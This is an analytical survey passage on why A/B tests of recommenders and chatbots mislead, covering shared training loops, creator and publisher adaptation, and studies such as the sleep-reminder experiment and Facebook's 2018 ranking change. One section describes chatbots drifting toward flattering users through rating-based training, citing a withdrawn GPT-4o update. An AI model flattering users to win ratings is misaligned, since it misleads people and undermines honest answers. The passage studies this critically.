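| 5% | 47% | 62% (impossible) |
| 10% | 21% | 38% |

The 62% figure is impossible because two separate groups can't each contain more than half the platform. Even at 47%, one test uses 94% of viewers and creators. If no size works, the paper suggests using clusters, a switchback or a budget split, if the market suits one of them. The last resort is a one-sided test, interpreted with the likely direction of its bias in mind.

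### Testing the removal or demotion of content

A safety change that removes posts shrinks the catalogue, and so does isolating a test group, so a company can easily mistake the effect of isolation for the effect of the change. Suppose a new rule removes 10% of exploration posts, and they are no better or worse matched to viewers than the rest. With $a = 14.9$, launching the rule would reduce view time by $1 - 0.9^{1/14.9}$, or 0.7%. If the company instead tests the rule in an isolated group with 10% of creators, that group has only 9% of the catalogue, and its view time is about 15% lower than that of ordinary users. The company might abandon a safety measure that has little effect on view time because the test makes the effect look about 20 times as large.

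The mistake can also make the change look safer than it is. If most abuse comes from new accounts, and isolation moves viewers towards established content, harmful exposures will fall in the isolated group even if the new rule does nothing.

The remedy is an equally isolated control group that keeps the old rule. Its view time would be about 14.3% below normal, against 14.9% for the treated group, and the ratio of the two groups' view times gives the correct loss of 0.7%. This works less well in very small groups. If good posts are already running out, removing another tenth may reduce view time more in the test than it would after launch. The real loss will also differ from the formula's prediction if some viewers find the removed posts especially engaging.

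Randomizing creators without isolation causes a different error, which the badge example shows in reverse. Suppose demotion lowers the appeal of an abusive post from 2 to 1, and a feed has four such posts alongside other content with a total appeal of 4. Demoting all four reduces their combined views among twelve viewers from 8 to 6, a cut of 25%. If the company demotes only two, those two get 2.4 views combined and the other two get 4.8, so demotion seems to halve exposure to abuse. Part of that difference comes from viewers moving to the two undemoted posts, which would have had 4 views combined without the test.

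For a simple demotion rule, randomizing viewers is usually better. All four posts are demoted for treated viewers and none for control viewers, and one person's view doesn't use up the post for anyone else. In this example the test gives the correct 25%. Isolation is more useful when the company needs to know how the rule affects creators, but it doesn't completely separate the two groups if both versions of the recommender still learn from the same data.

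## When the system learns from the people in the test

Most recommenders keep learning from their users. People respond to what the system shows them, and the company logs their responses and trains the next model on the log. In an ordinary A/B test, the log mixes responses from treated and control users, so each version learns partly from behaviour that the other caused.

Si (2024), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, writes the loop as

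$$M_t = F(M_{t-1}, D_{t-1}),$$

where $M_t$ is the model in period $t$, $D_{t-1}$ is the data from the period before, and $F$ is the training procedure. If everyone had the new version, every $D$ would contain only behaviour under the new version. If no one had it, every $D$ would contain only behaviour under the old one. The test's model comes from a mixture that neither world would produce.

Suppose a platform ranks videos by adding up two predictions: whether the viewer will finish the video and how long the viewer will stay. A new formula gives more weight to staying, so treated users see more long videos. The shared log then contains more long videos than it would under the old formula, but fewer than it would after a full launch. Because the predictions are learned from this log, they change for both groups, even though the control group's formula stays the same.

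### What pooled data does to the estimate

The term "symbiosis bias" comes from *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Cong and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's model, a user's outcome depends on which version the user gets and on how much other users' data improves that version.

For example, suppose satisfaction starts at 10 and a new ranking adds 3 by itself. Training either ranking on a full log of data from the new one adds 4, and training either on a full log from the old one adds 2. Launching the new ranking would therefore raise satisfaction from 12 (10 + 2) to 17 (10 + 3 + 4).

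| Half of users treated | New version | Old version | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on one version (the truth) | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Both versions train on pooled data | 16 | 13 | 3 |
| Each version trains on its own data | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Clusters holding 70% of the useful data | 16.7 | 12.3 | 4.4 |

When the data is pooled, the old version also learns from the new version's better data, so the test shows a gain of 3 points instead of the true 5. If the old version's data were more useful, adding 4 points where the new version's added 2, the true gain would be 1 point, but the pooled test would still show 3.

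More generally, let $\gamma_{ab}$ be what version $a$ gains from version $b$'s data, with 1 for the new version and 0 for the old. In an evenly split test with pooled data, the error is

$$\tfrac12\left(\gamma_{00} + \gamma_{10} - \gamma_{11} - \gamma_{01}\right),$$

multiplied by the overall strength of learning between users. In the example it is (2 + 2 − 4 − 4)/2 = −2. Any of the four terms can be the large one, so the direction of the error isn't knowable from the fact of pooling alone.

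Brennan and colleagues simulated 100 users choosing among up to 1,000 items and tested four recommendation algorithms against each other in pairs. In the worst cases, pooled data exaggerated how often people took up an algorithm's recommendations by nearly a factor of ten. The bias was often lopsided because one algorithm gained much more from the other's data than vice versa.

Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a real test on a large recommender. The test assigned whole countries to treatment or control and boosted recently published content in the treated ones. Control countries also watched more new content during the test, and the increase was larger where their viewing overlapped more with that of treated countries. Among treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. One would expect this pattern if data about new content leaked through the shared model.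 But the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous evidence.

Clusters work here as they do for friends, except that the links join people whose data helps predict each other's tastes. In the example, clustering works better than separating the data because more than half of the useful data stays inside each cluster. In the main simulations, clustering removed less bias than separating the data did, but it didn't add a new bias by leaving the models with too little data.

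### Separate training data

Training each version only on its own users' data, the obvious remedy, works worst when the treatment share is small. At 10% in the example, the new version gets a tenth of its full log, worth 0.4, and the old version gets nine tenths of its own, worth 1.8. The measured gain falls to 1.6, well below the 3 that pooling gives. The company can make the comparison fairer by training the control version on an equally small group and leaving the other 80% of users out of the analysis. That raises the estimate to 3.2, but both models are still short of data. Real models usually gain less from each extra record as their data grows, so the loss from splitting the data may be smaller on a very large platform.

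Training each version only on its own data fixes one problem that more data would not. Suppose the new version has data on which customers are new and offers them a discount, while the old version lacks that data. New customers buy less than regulars anyway. If the old version trains on the shared log, it learns that discounts go with low sales and stops offering them, even to people a discount would have persuaded to buy. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates this kind of mistake. In the simulation, the mistake disappeared within a day or so when a platform moved everyone to a simpler model that trained only on the previous day's data, but persisted when the two models shared a log in an A/B test.

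Si compared pooled and separate data with two alternatives in simulations of the video example. One alternative freezes both versions at the start of the test, and the other, weighted training, is explained below. Si ran each test 100 times, with 1.28 million users per run. The table gives the average error in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets. The last column covers tests of two *identical* versions, where a correct analysis would report a significant difference about 5% of the time.

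| Training during the test | Half of users treated | A fifth treated | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 1.8 (0.2) | 1.7 (0.2) | 4% |
| Both versions frozen | 1.1 (0.1) | 1.3 (0.1) | 6% |
| Separate data | −0.3 (1.5) | −1.9 (2.0) | 94% |
| Weighted training | 0.2 (0.4) | 0.2 (0.4) | 45% |

Freezing the versions stops them from influencing each other, but the error stays large because freezing also stops each version from learning from its own users, as it would after launch.

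The startling 94% arises because two copies of a model that train on different users drift apart by chance, and everyone in a group shares the drift of that group's copy. The usual standard error treats each user as an independent observation, but for this purpose the test has only two, one model per group. This is the most extreme form of the clustering problem. Training several copies of each version on separate users would show how much they drift, but would leave even less data for each copy.

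### Weighted training

Si's own proposal keeps all the data but counts some records more than others. An extra model estimates the probability that a record with features $x$ came from the treatment group. If $p$ is the treatment share, each record gets these weights when the two versions retrain:

$$w_{\text{new}}(x) = \frac{P(\text{treated} \mid x)}{p}, \qquad w_{\text{old}}(x) = \frac{1 - P(\text{treated} \mid x)}{1-p}.$$

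Suppose half of users get the new version, which shows 40% short videos, and the other half get the old version, which shows 60%. The pooled log is half short and half long. A short video in the log has a 40% chance of coming from a user on the new version. Dividing that by the share of users on the new version gives its weight for that version, 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. A long video's weight is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. The weighted log is then 40% short and 60% long, the same mix as the new version's data.

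Little information is lost in this case. A common measure of effective sample size divides the number of records by the average squared weight, which here is (0.64 + 1.44)/2 = 1.04. The new version therefore learns from the equivalent of 96% of the log. With separate data, it would learn from 50%. Si proves that this weighting has the smallest average squared weight of all those that recover the right mix.

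The advantage disappears when the two versions behave so differently that you can tell which one produced each record. The weights then become 0 and 2, and weighted training becomes separate training. The formula also assumes that people respond to an item the same way whichever version shows it. If they don't, the weights must account for the response too. The company still has to train two models, plus one to estimate the weights. The usual confidence intervals can't be trusted here either, because the false-alarm rate in Si's simulations was 45%, though it was only about 10% for viewing time and finishing rates.

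Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026), in *BAFF*, try a cruder compromise for models that bid for advertising space. The new model trains on a record from the old one only if the new model would have ranked the same advert highly enough and its bid would not have been too far below the old model's. The company chooses how strict to make each condition, and can switch either one off. In their simulation, the two models chose different adverts 80% of the time. Keeping only the 22% of old records in which the old model picked the new model's first choice produced a model closer to the ideal than pooling or separating the data.

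They then tested the idea live for one advertiser. They gave all traffic to the new model for two days to create a reference model free of the old model's data, split traffic between the models for two days to create a mixed log, and compared different training rules for three days. The cost per click, in local currency, was 19.58 for the reference model, 9.73 for the model with pooled data, 10.74 for the one with separate data, and 20.02 for one that filtered records by price alone. The comparison with the reference model is not decisive, because its confidence interval runs from 13.33 to 32.16 and overlaps those of all the others. In the simulation, filtering by price alone had also done no better than pooling. The staged design seems more useful than the result, since few tests of this problem include a reference model.

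### When a pooled test still picks the better version

A company may care less about the size of an effect than about which version to launch. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* works out when a pooled test leads to the right choice. This depends on exploration, meaning how often an algorithm tries options with little data instead of showing whatever has done best so far.

Suppose 80% of viewers like one video and 20% like another. A greedy algorithm shows each video once, then always shows the one with the better average. There is a 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% chance that the first viewer of the good video dislikes it and the first viewer of the bad one likes it. The algorithm then shows the bad video forever, because the good video's average stays at zero and the bad video's average never falls that low. Its expected loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of users. A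 well-designed exploring algorithm still shows the bad video occasionally, but its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of users.

When the two run in a pooled test, the exploring algorithm keeps showing the good video, so the shared log soon reflects how good it is and the greedy algorithm corrects its mistake without exploring. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that the greedy algorithm's total expected loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs, while the exploring algorithm's keeps growing. The greedy algorithm therefore wins the test, but launching it removes the exploring algorithm whose data it relied on.

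If an algorithm is worse because it explores *too much*, the pooled test ranks it correctly, since sharing data doesn't stop it from wasting views on bad videos. The proofs cover particular families of algorithms and assume that all users have the same tastes, so they are more a guide to which comparisons to distrust than a rule for real recommenders.

During a gradual rollout, the average outcome across *all* users should improve as more of them get the apparent winner. If it gets worse, the winner may have been relying on data from its rival's exploration. This signal can appear very late. In a simulated rollout of the greedy algorithm, total losses jumped only when about 96% of users had it, so a company that stopped at 50% to make its decision would have missed the problem.

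### The sleep-reminder experiment

Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report the most striking field evidence on training loops in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. They studied one of China's largest short-video platforms, which has more than 400 million daily users. The platform had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, kindly telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

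Between 1 and 5 a.m. from April 29 to May 6, 2022, the platform raised these clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. Each user's boost ended once one of the clips had appeared in their feed. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 treated and 100,000 control users who were active on the first day. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control users, who could still see one without the boost.

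Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treatment group and total use by 2.18%. Users see about 400 recommended videos a day, so boosting one clip changed at most about 0.25% of a day's recommendations and about 0.03% of those over the eight-day campaign.

The averages include the many treated users who never saw a clip. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw one because of the boost. Such a large response to half a minute of video is a good reason to check both the statistics and the explanation.

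The main figures come from regressions with one row per user per day, 1.6 million rows in all. One person's days resemble each other, so the standard errors should treat each user's rows as a group. Luo and colleagues report "robust" errors, which allow for unequal variances, but they don't say that they grouped rows by user. The standard error for total use, 0.0016, is also what 1.6 million independent observations would give.

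They also report weekly regressions with one row per user, which avoid the problem. The error for total use in the campaign week is about 0.44% of the control average in the weekly regressions, compared with 0.17% in the daily version. The table uses the weekly figures, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Week | Change in late-night use | Change in total use |
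|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | 13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | 2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 2 weeks later | 6.1% (4.3 to 8.0) | 0.8% (−0.1 to 1.7) |
| 4 weeks later | 4.9% (3.2 to 6.7) | 0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks later | 3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | 0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The late-night effect remains clearly significant after the correction, even in week eight. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is weaker, because the rise reached the usual 5% significance level in only three of the eight weeks after the campaign.

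### Did the recommender learn it?

Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity-related content. Because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence that they liked it. The campaign forced the system to show them this content, they responded, and the system changed what it showed them from then on.

Their model adds a threshold. Let $m_0$ be the share of such content that the system thinks a user wants, $\theta$ the share the user really wants, and $\omega$ the weight the system gives to new data. The system changes the feed only if

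$$\omega\,|\theta - m_0| > \Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest change worth making. Suppose the system believes 5%, the truth is 15% and the threshold is 3 percentage points. If ordinary data has a weight of 0.2, the system's estimate moves by 2 points and the feed stays as it is. If the campaign's data has a weight of 0.5, the estimate moves by 5 points, and the feed goes to 10%. A temporary boost can have a lasting effect this way.

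The mix of recommended videos did change, and it stayed changed after the boost ended:

| Category | Share of control group's recommendations | Change in campaign week | Change over next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
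| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. The daily rows also contain repeated observations, over up to eight weeks, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported.

Oddly, games gained more recommendations than celebrity content did. Luo and colleagues explain this by how often each category appeared in the feeds of users who liked celebrity content. They scored 38 categories on this measure before the experiment, and those with higher scores gained more recommendations, with a slope of 797 (p < 0.001).

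The clips may instead have worked as advertisements. Seeing a favourite actor may have made people want to watch celebrity videos and similar content, even if the recommender hadn't discovered a hidden taste. To distinguish the two explanations, Luo and colleagues looked at the conversion rate, the share of recommended videos that people actually played. Advertising should raise it most in celebrity-related categories. But it rose in almost every category, and its slope against the same score was 153, which isn't distinguishable from zero (p = 0.23). The researchers infer that the system got better at choosing videos within each category.

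The flat slope is weaker evidence against advertising than it seems. If a clip makes someone want more celebrity videos, a good recommender supplies more of them, including some that are less appealing than the first few. The conversion rate can then stay level even though demand has risen, so more supply with steady conversion is consistent with either account.

Luo and colleagues also consider whether the clips made people fonder of the platform in general, and point out that live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change. But the weekly interval for live streams in the campaign week runs from about −2% to +3%, so live-stream viewing could have risen as much as total use did. The results for different kinds of user are also largely inconclusive. The effect on celebrity recommendations looked largest among people who had previously seen a moderate amount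 of celebrity content, as the theory predicts, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

Habit is harder to rule out than they suggest. Someone who stayed up watching videos during the campaign may have kept doing so after it ended. The platform's ranking scores depend partly on the time of day, so if the system recommends more games and anime at 2 a.m., more late-night viewing would by itself shift the mix of recommendations. Comparing the feeds of treated and control users at the same hour would show how much of the shift this explains.

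Learning by the recommender still seems likely to have contributed to the late-night use, because a system that retrains on viewing data would almost certainly be affected by a week of changed viewing. The experiment lacks a group that saw the clips without the recommender learning from their response. The platform could have chosen a random half of the treated users and left their campaign-week behaviour out of the training data. If late-night use then fell back to normal in that half and stayed high in the other, the training loop would be the cause.

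### Is the estimate a lower bound?

The platform trained its recommender on data from all users, so what it learned from the treated 10% may also have influenced the control group's recommendations. Luo and colleagues argue that this made the groups more alike and that their estimates are therefore lower bounds. They expect the spillover to be small because few users were treated, the boost changed little of the feed, the platform updated its models in batches, and each person's recommendations depend mainly on that person's own history.

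The argument holds if the campaign's data pushed control users in the same direction as treated ones. In the test that Brennan and colleagues studied, the control countries moved in the same direction as the treated ones, which makes this plausible but not certain. If the shared model learned to show more games to everyone, and control users who had never wanted them used the app less, the gap between the groups would widen and the estimate would be too high. The estimate is therefore probably conservative, but it can't be called a lower bound.

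### Chatbots that train on ratings

A chatbot has a training loop if its developer uses ratings or conversations to train later models, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up ratings in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew. Suppose the old version of a chatbot flatters the user in 30% of replies and the new version in 10%. The company gives the new version to 10% of users, and halfway through the test it fine-tunes both versions on a sample of everyone's conversations. In that sample, 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28% of replies are flattering. If fine-tuning moves each version's rate halfway towards the sample's, the new version rises from 10% to 19% and the old one falls from 30% to 29%, so the difference between them shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10.

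The difference between the groups has halved, from 20 to 10, and almost all of the change is in the new version. Zheng and Zhao call this kind of error algorithm adaptation bias. After a launch, the new version would train on its own replies, which would remove this pull back towards flattery. But if people give more thumbs-up to flattering replies, training on ratings would still push it towards flattery. A test with pooled ratings can't separate the two effects.

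The feedback loop also continues after the test ends. If the company rejects the new version, its conversations and ratings stay in the log, and the next model learns from them. Users who were in the control group will then talk to a model that the rejected version helped to train, and that model may be the baseline for the next test. Recording which version produced each reply takes little effort, and without that record the company can't later remove the rejected version's data or weight it differently.

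Unlike recommenders that retrain every day, chatbots can usually be kept fixed for a few weeks, which prevents leakage through training during the test. The result describes the current versions but not how they would change after learning from their own users. To measure those changes too, the developer could train a successor to each version on that version's ratings alone, using equal amounts of data, and then test the successors against each other. This follows the same logic as the staged advertising test, but it requires training two successors when the developer needs only one.

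Weighted training would need less data, but it is poorly suited to a change in manner. Flattering and blunt replies are easy to tell apart, so many weights would be close to zero and much of the pooled data would add little to training. People's ratings may also depend on what they are used to. Someone who has had three weeks of praise may mark down a blunt reply that a user of the new version would find normal, so the same reply would produce a different training signal depending on which group rated it.

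## Measuring how content producers respond

A recommender can retrain overnight, but the people who make the content it recommends adapt much more slowly. They have to notice that a different kind of post now gets a larger audience, decide that it is worth making, and make it. An ordinary A/B test often ends before they have done this, and a small test gives them little reason to change what they make.

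### Why creators ignore a small test

Suppose a political commentator can write harsh posts or calm ones. Under the old ranking, a harsh post gets 1,200 views and a calm one gets 1,000. A new ranking, meant to improve the tone of debate, would give a harsh post 900 views and a calm one 1,500. The company randomly assigns viewers to the two rankings, so the commentator's audience includes people on both.

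| Share of the audience treated | Views of a harsh post | Views of a calm post | Gain from switching to calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,200 | 1,000 | −200 |
| 5% | 1,185 | 1,025 | −160 |
| 25% | 1,125 | 1,125 | 0 |
| 50% | 1,050 | 1,250 | +200 |
| 100% | 900 | 1,500 | +600 |

At a treatment share of 5%, harsh posts still get more views, so even a commentator who tracks views closely and cares about nothing else would keep writing them. Calm posts get more views once the share exceeds 25%. If they take extra work that the commentator values at 200 views each, switching is worthwhile only above 50%. A test at 5% would therefore show no response from a commentator who would switch after a full launch.

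The commentator would also struggle to notice the change. In the 5% test, a calm post gains 25 views. If views have a standard deviation of 500 across posts, the commentator would need about 6,300 calm posts before the test and as many during it to detect that gain reliably. A full launch adds 500 views to each calm post, so 16 calm posts before the launch and 16 after it would be enough.

The company can't solve this problem by comparing creators who happen to have more treated viewers with those who have fewer. Among creators with 1,000 regular viewers each, about 19 in 20 would have between 3.6% and 6.4% of them treated, so their incentives would barely differ.

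### What a producer test needs

The test has to treat most of each creator's audience. The company can do this by assigning creators together with their viewers, or by choosing markets with their own creators, such as countries that don't share a language. The test also has to run long enough for creators to see several results and finish new work, which might take days for a short video and months for a documentary.

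The test should measure what creators post, how often they post and who is still posting. Software can count posts, but someone has to judge their tone or accuracy, preferably without knowing which test group they came from. Averages should include every creator assigned to a group at the start, because averaging only those still active would leave out anyone the change drove away.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect some creators to stop producing content altogether. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models creators who benefit from attention but must put effort into making good content. In the model, the feed that earns the platform the most gives no attention to creators below an ability cutoff and a substantial amount to those just above it. A ranking change that moves the cutoff slightly could therefore leave some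 creators with no audience. The paper also cites a study of Reddit in which anonymous users' posting responded strongly to attention, even though they had little money or reputation to gain.

Creators can respond only to what they can see. *Creator-Side Recommender System* points out that people who post on the short-video app Kwai see their likes and comments but not how long viewers watch. Those who receive more likes and comments are more likely to post again, although people who make better videos might get more of both and keep posting anyway. A ranking change that raises watch time without affecting likes or comments may give Kwai's creators little to react to.

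### Kuaishou's test of a system for creators

Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, has published one of the few tests designed to measure creators' behaviour. It tested a system that takes each new video and looks for 200 people likely to respond to it, whereas an ordinary recommender takes a viewer and looks for suitable videos. The company gave the new system's choices 2% of all exposures and left the rest to the ordinary recommender.

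Kuaishou isolated the treated viewers and creators from the rest, so everyone who could see a treated creator's work on the app had the new version. Isolation has drawbacks, but it removes the dilution in the commentator example.

Kuaishou expected creators to change slowly, so its seven-day tests of successive versions used a faster measure, the number of new videos that reached 1,000 or 10,000 exposures. The first version raised these counts by 11.7% and 8.4%. The system had found only 200 viewers for each video, so the ordinary recommender must have supplied most of the additional audience, presumably by using the early responses to identify who liked the video.

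A separate 21-day test of the final version counted the creators who posted at least once a day. That number rose gradually and was 2.9% higher by the end, so a one-week test would have missed much of the increase. The eventual effect could be larger if creators had not finished adjusting, or smaller if they came to care less about the extra attention.

Kuaishou calculates that each 1% increase in videos reaching a wide audience went with a 0.13% increase in active creators. By that ratio, the first version's gains would correspond to only 1.1% to 1.5% more active creators, which would be hard to detect in a week. But the ratio comes from a system that gives new videos more exposure. If a company instead demoted harsh posts, calm posts might gain as much exposure as harsh ones lost. The number of widely seen posts could then stay the same even if creators changed their tone completely. Counting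 active creators would also miss that change, because it doesn't measure what people post.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. Hagey and Horwitz describe the points system behind the change in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on internal documents. A like was worth 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, before adjustments for how well people knew each other. Without those adjustments, a post with 200 likes and 2 significant comments would score 260, while a post that started an argument and got 50 likes and 20 significant comments would score 650.

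Publishers and political parties noticed the ranking change. That autumn, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to Facebook that BuzzFeed's staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team blamed the ranking change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

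According to the memos, tests in August 2018 showed that the change had slowed the decline in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz don't explain how the tests worked. If Facebook had kept some users on the old ranking and compared them with everyone else, the comparison would have missed most of the effect of parties' new tone, because both groups' feeds would have drawn on the same, angrier supply of posts. A comparison after launch therefore has the same problem as a small test before launch.

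The parties' accounts show that some producers believed they were responding to the algorithm, but the parties also had a reason to blame Facebook for their own choices. A Washington Post report carried by Stars and Stripes (2021) describes an independent analysis of Polish parties' official pages, which found that the most widely shared posts were more often negative after 2018. That fits the complaints. But the opposition party Civic Platform seemed to turn negative in 2015, after losing elections and well before the ranking change. The governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis left out unofficial pages, where much of the parties' fighting took place.

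In the United States, Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022) conclude in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* that the change may have doubled the total shares of local Republican parties' posts relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019. Democratic parties posted more often, but Republican posts received 1,684,586 shares in those six months, twice the Democratic total, according to Miami University's *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility* (2022).

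The researchers compared Facebook with Twitter from 2016 to 2021 and found no similar jump on Twitter in autumn 2018. Reuning cautioned that they could not say what caused the jump on Facebook without seeing the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Meta, Facebook's parent company, called the finding implausible. It said that the change had reduced public content in people's feeds and that the trend coincided with a divisive election cycle. The Twitter comparison is evidence against the election explanation, but it isn't decisive because the two sites had different users. The study also measures how audiences responded to the parties, so even proof that the algorithm caused the jump wouldn't show that the parties had changed what they wrote.

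A staggered launch could have produced better evidence. Polish parties write mainly for Polish voters, so switching the whole country to the new ranking reaches almost all of their audience. Facebook could have launched the change in one country after another, in random order, and compared parties' posts in countries that had the change with posts in countries still waiting for it. Elections would have made the comparison noisy, but it would have measured what parties wrote, without relying on what they said about their motives.

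### New thumbnails on Roblox

Zheng and Zhao describe a smaller case at Roblox that suggests creators adapt only after a launch. Roblox redesigned the thumbnails in its recommendation feed and launched the new format in two phases, each for a different segment of users. An A/B test before each launch showed no significant effect on the main measures, but Roblox's analyses after each launch showed an improvement.

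Creators updated their images to suit the new format after its first release, which might explain the improvement. Zheng and Zhao also suggest that items favoured by the new format got more exposure and engagement, which led the recommender to promote them further. As with their ranking tests, they give no magnitudes and don't explain the later comparison, so other causes are possible.

The second phase casts doubt on the first explanation. If creators had already updated their images after the first launch, those updates should have improved the second test's results, but it also found no significant effect. The two segments may have used different games, creators may have been slow to update, or the second test may have been too small. Zheng and Zhao don't give enough detail to tell.

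Roblox could have checked by sending instructions for the new format to a random half of creators at launch. If those creators updated sooner and their games gained more players, the images probably contributed to the gain. Competition between games would complicate this test, since some of the extra players might come from the other half's games.

### Pages rewritten for an AI ranker

People who publish on the web now have an incentive to write for chatbots and AI search engines, which choose which pages to read and cite. *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026) simulated what could happen if many publishers did so repeatedly. It used documents from six domains: retail, video games, books, web questions, news and debate. Each domain had 20 queries, with 5 to 10 competing documents per query.

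In each of 20 rounds, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranked the competing documents. A statistical model then picked the 5 features, out of 25, that best distinguished the top 10% of documents from the rest. The features included length, headings and the number of citations. GPT-5.4-mini rewrote about 29% of the remaining documents to bring those features closer to the winners' average, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The ranker never changed. Every five rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the documents for accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

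At the start, documents that resembled the winners also tended to be slightly better. The correlation between resemblance and quality weakened in all six domains, falling by 0.068 on average and from 0.202 to 0.095 in the web domain. In three domains, Gao and colleagues also had the rewriter aim at randomly chosen features, to check whether any repeated rewriting would have the same effect.

| Change in the correlation over 20 rounds | Features of top-ranked documents | Random features |
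|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Imitation explains this pattern well. If good pages tend to have clear headings and the producers of weaker pages then add them, headings are no longer a good sign of quality. Average quality hardly changed in several domains and rose in retail, so the pages didn't necessarily get worse.

The results also don't establish that the ranker got worse at recognizing good pages. The correlation compares a page's quality with its resemblance to the winners on five features, not with its actual rank. The ranker reads the whole text and may still have ranked better pages higher for other reasons. The correlations were also weak from the start, so resemblance to the winners on those features had never been a good guide to quality.

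A simulation can show that this kind of drift is possible under its rules, but not how many publishers will take part, how quickly they will act or what the work will cost them. A round doesn't correspond to any number of days. The simulated publishers learned exactly which features were associated with success, and they ignored what their rivals might do next. They could edit existing pages but not flood the web with new ones. They mostly kept to the facts, though real publishers may be less scrupulous. An audit found invented material in only 3.4% of the rewrites it checked.

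The simulation also gives the ranker its documents, whereas a real AI search engine has to find them first. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined 90 days of answers from such engines in two markets and found that retrieval explained much more of the difference in citations between pages than the pages' own properties did. ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned. Within a website, pages whose titles and paragraphs matched people's questions got more citations, but pages that followed the usual optimization advice did not. Publishers may therefore put a lot of work into changes that don't earn them more citations.

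Real rankers also change in response. Ticong (2026), in *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, reports that Google's spam policies now explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers.

### What publishers have done so far

Publishers are already writing for AI systems. A common tactic is to publish a list of the best products in a category and put one's own product first. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, has published nearly 300 such lists. In *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, lilyraynyc examined Google's AI answers to 100 business queries between April and June 2026. lilyraynyc reports that these lists have been among the most effective ways to influence AI answers, but warns that for many brands they could now help rivals instead.

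The website Glasp documented its own changes in more detail. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) explains that in January 2026 the company began rewriting page titles as questions and opening summaries as self-contained answers in a collection of hundreds of thousands of pages about YouTube videos. Glasp also checked which nonexistent pages AI crawlers had tried to open and created pages to match the most frequent requests.

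Visits from ChatGPT to that collection grew 6.1-fold between January and May, but visits to the rest of the site grew 3.5-fold without any of these changes. After allowing for the earlier trend, Watanabe and Nakayashiki estimate that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.31 to 2.54. They then repeated the calculation with false start dates in the previous six months, and some of those produced jumps about as large (p = 0.16). So even a company with its own server logs and a huge collection of pages couldn't be sure that its changes had increased visits. Real publishers get much less reliable feedback than the simulated ones did, which might slow their adaptation or lead them to make the wrong changes.

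In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied 30 large news sites from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, to May 2024, when Google introduced AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results. About three quarters of the sites blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. In the six weeks after a site began blocking AI crawlers, its traffic was about 7% lower than if it had followed the trend at sites that weren't blocking them. After about 20 weeks, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

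The news sites didn't publish more text. Compared with large retail sites, their pages gained 68% more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50% more advertising and tracking components. Zhao and Berman think the sites were adding features that chatbots can't easily copy and trying to earn more from advertising as traffic fell. The comparison with retailers can't separate the effect of AI from other pressures on news publishers in those years, but the blocking was clearly aimed at AI companies. A test of how an assistant cites its sources should therefore track both what publishers write and whether they still let its crawler in.

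None of these studies randomized an assistant's behaviour. An AI company could do so by randomly assigning many topics to either a new citation rule or the old one. For example, the new rule could apply to every user's questions about tents, and the old rule to questions about lawnmowers. The same rule would then apply to the whole AI audience of a site that reviews only tents. After several months, the company could compare how pages in the two sets of topics had changed. Large publishers would be harder to study, because a newspaper that covers both tents and lawnmowers usually makes a single decision about whether to block the crawler.

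## Measuring how users change with exposure

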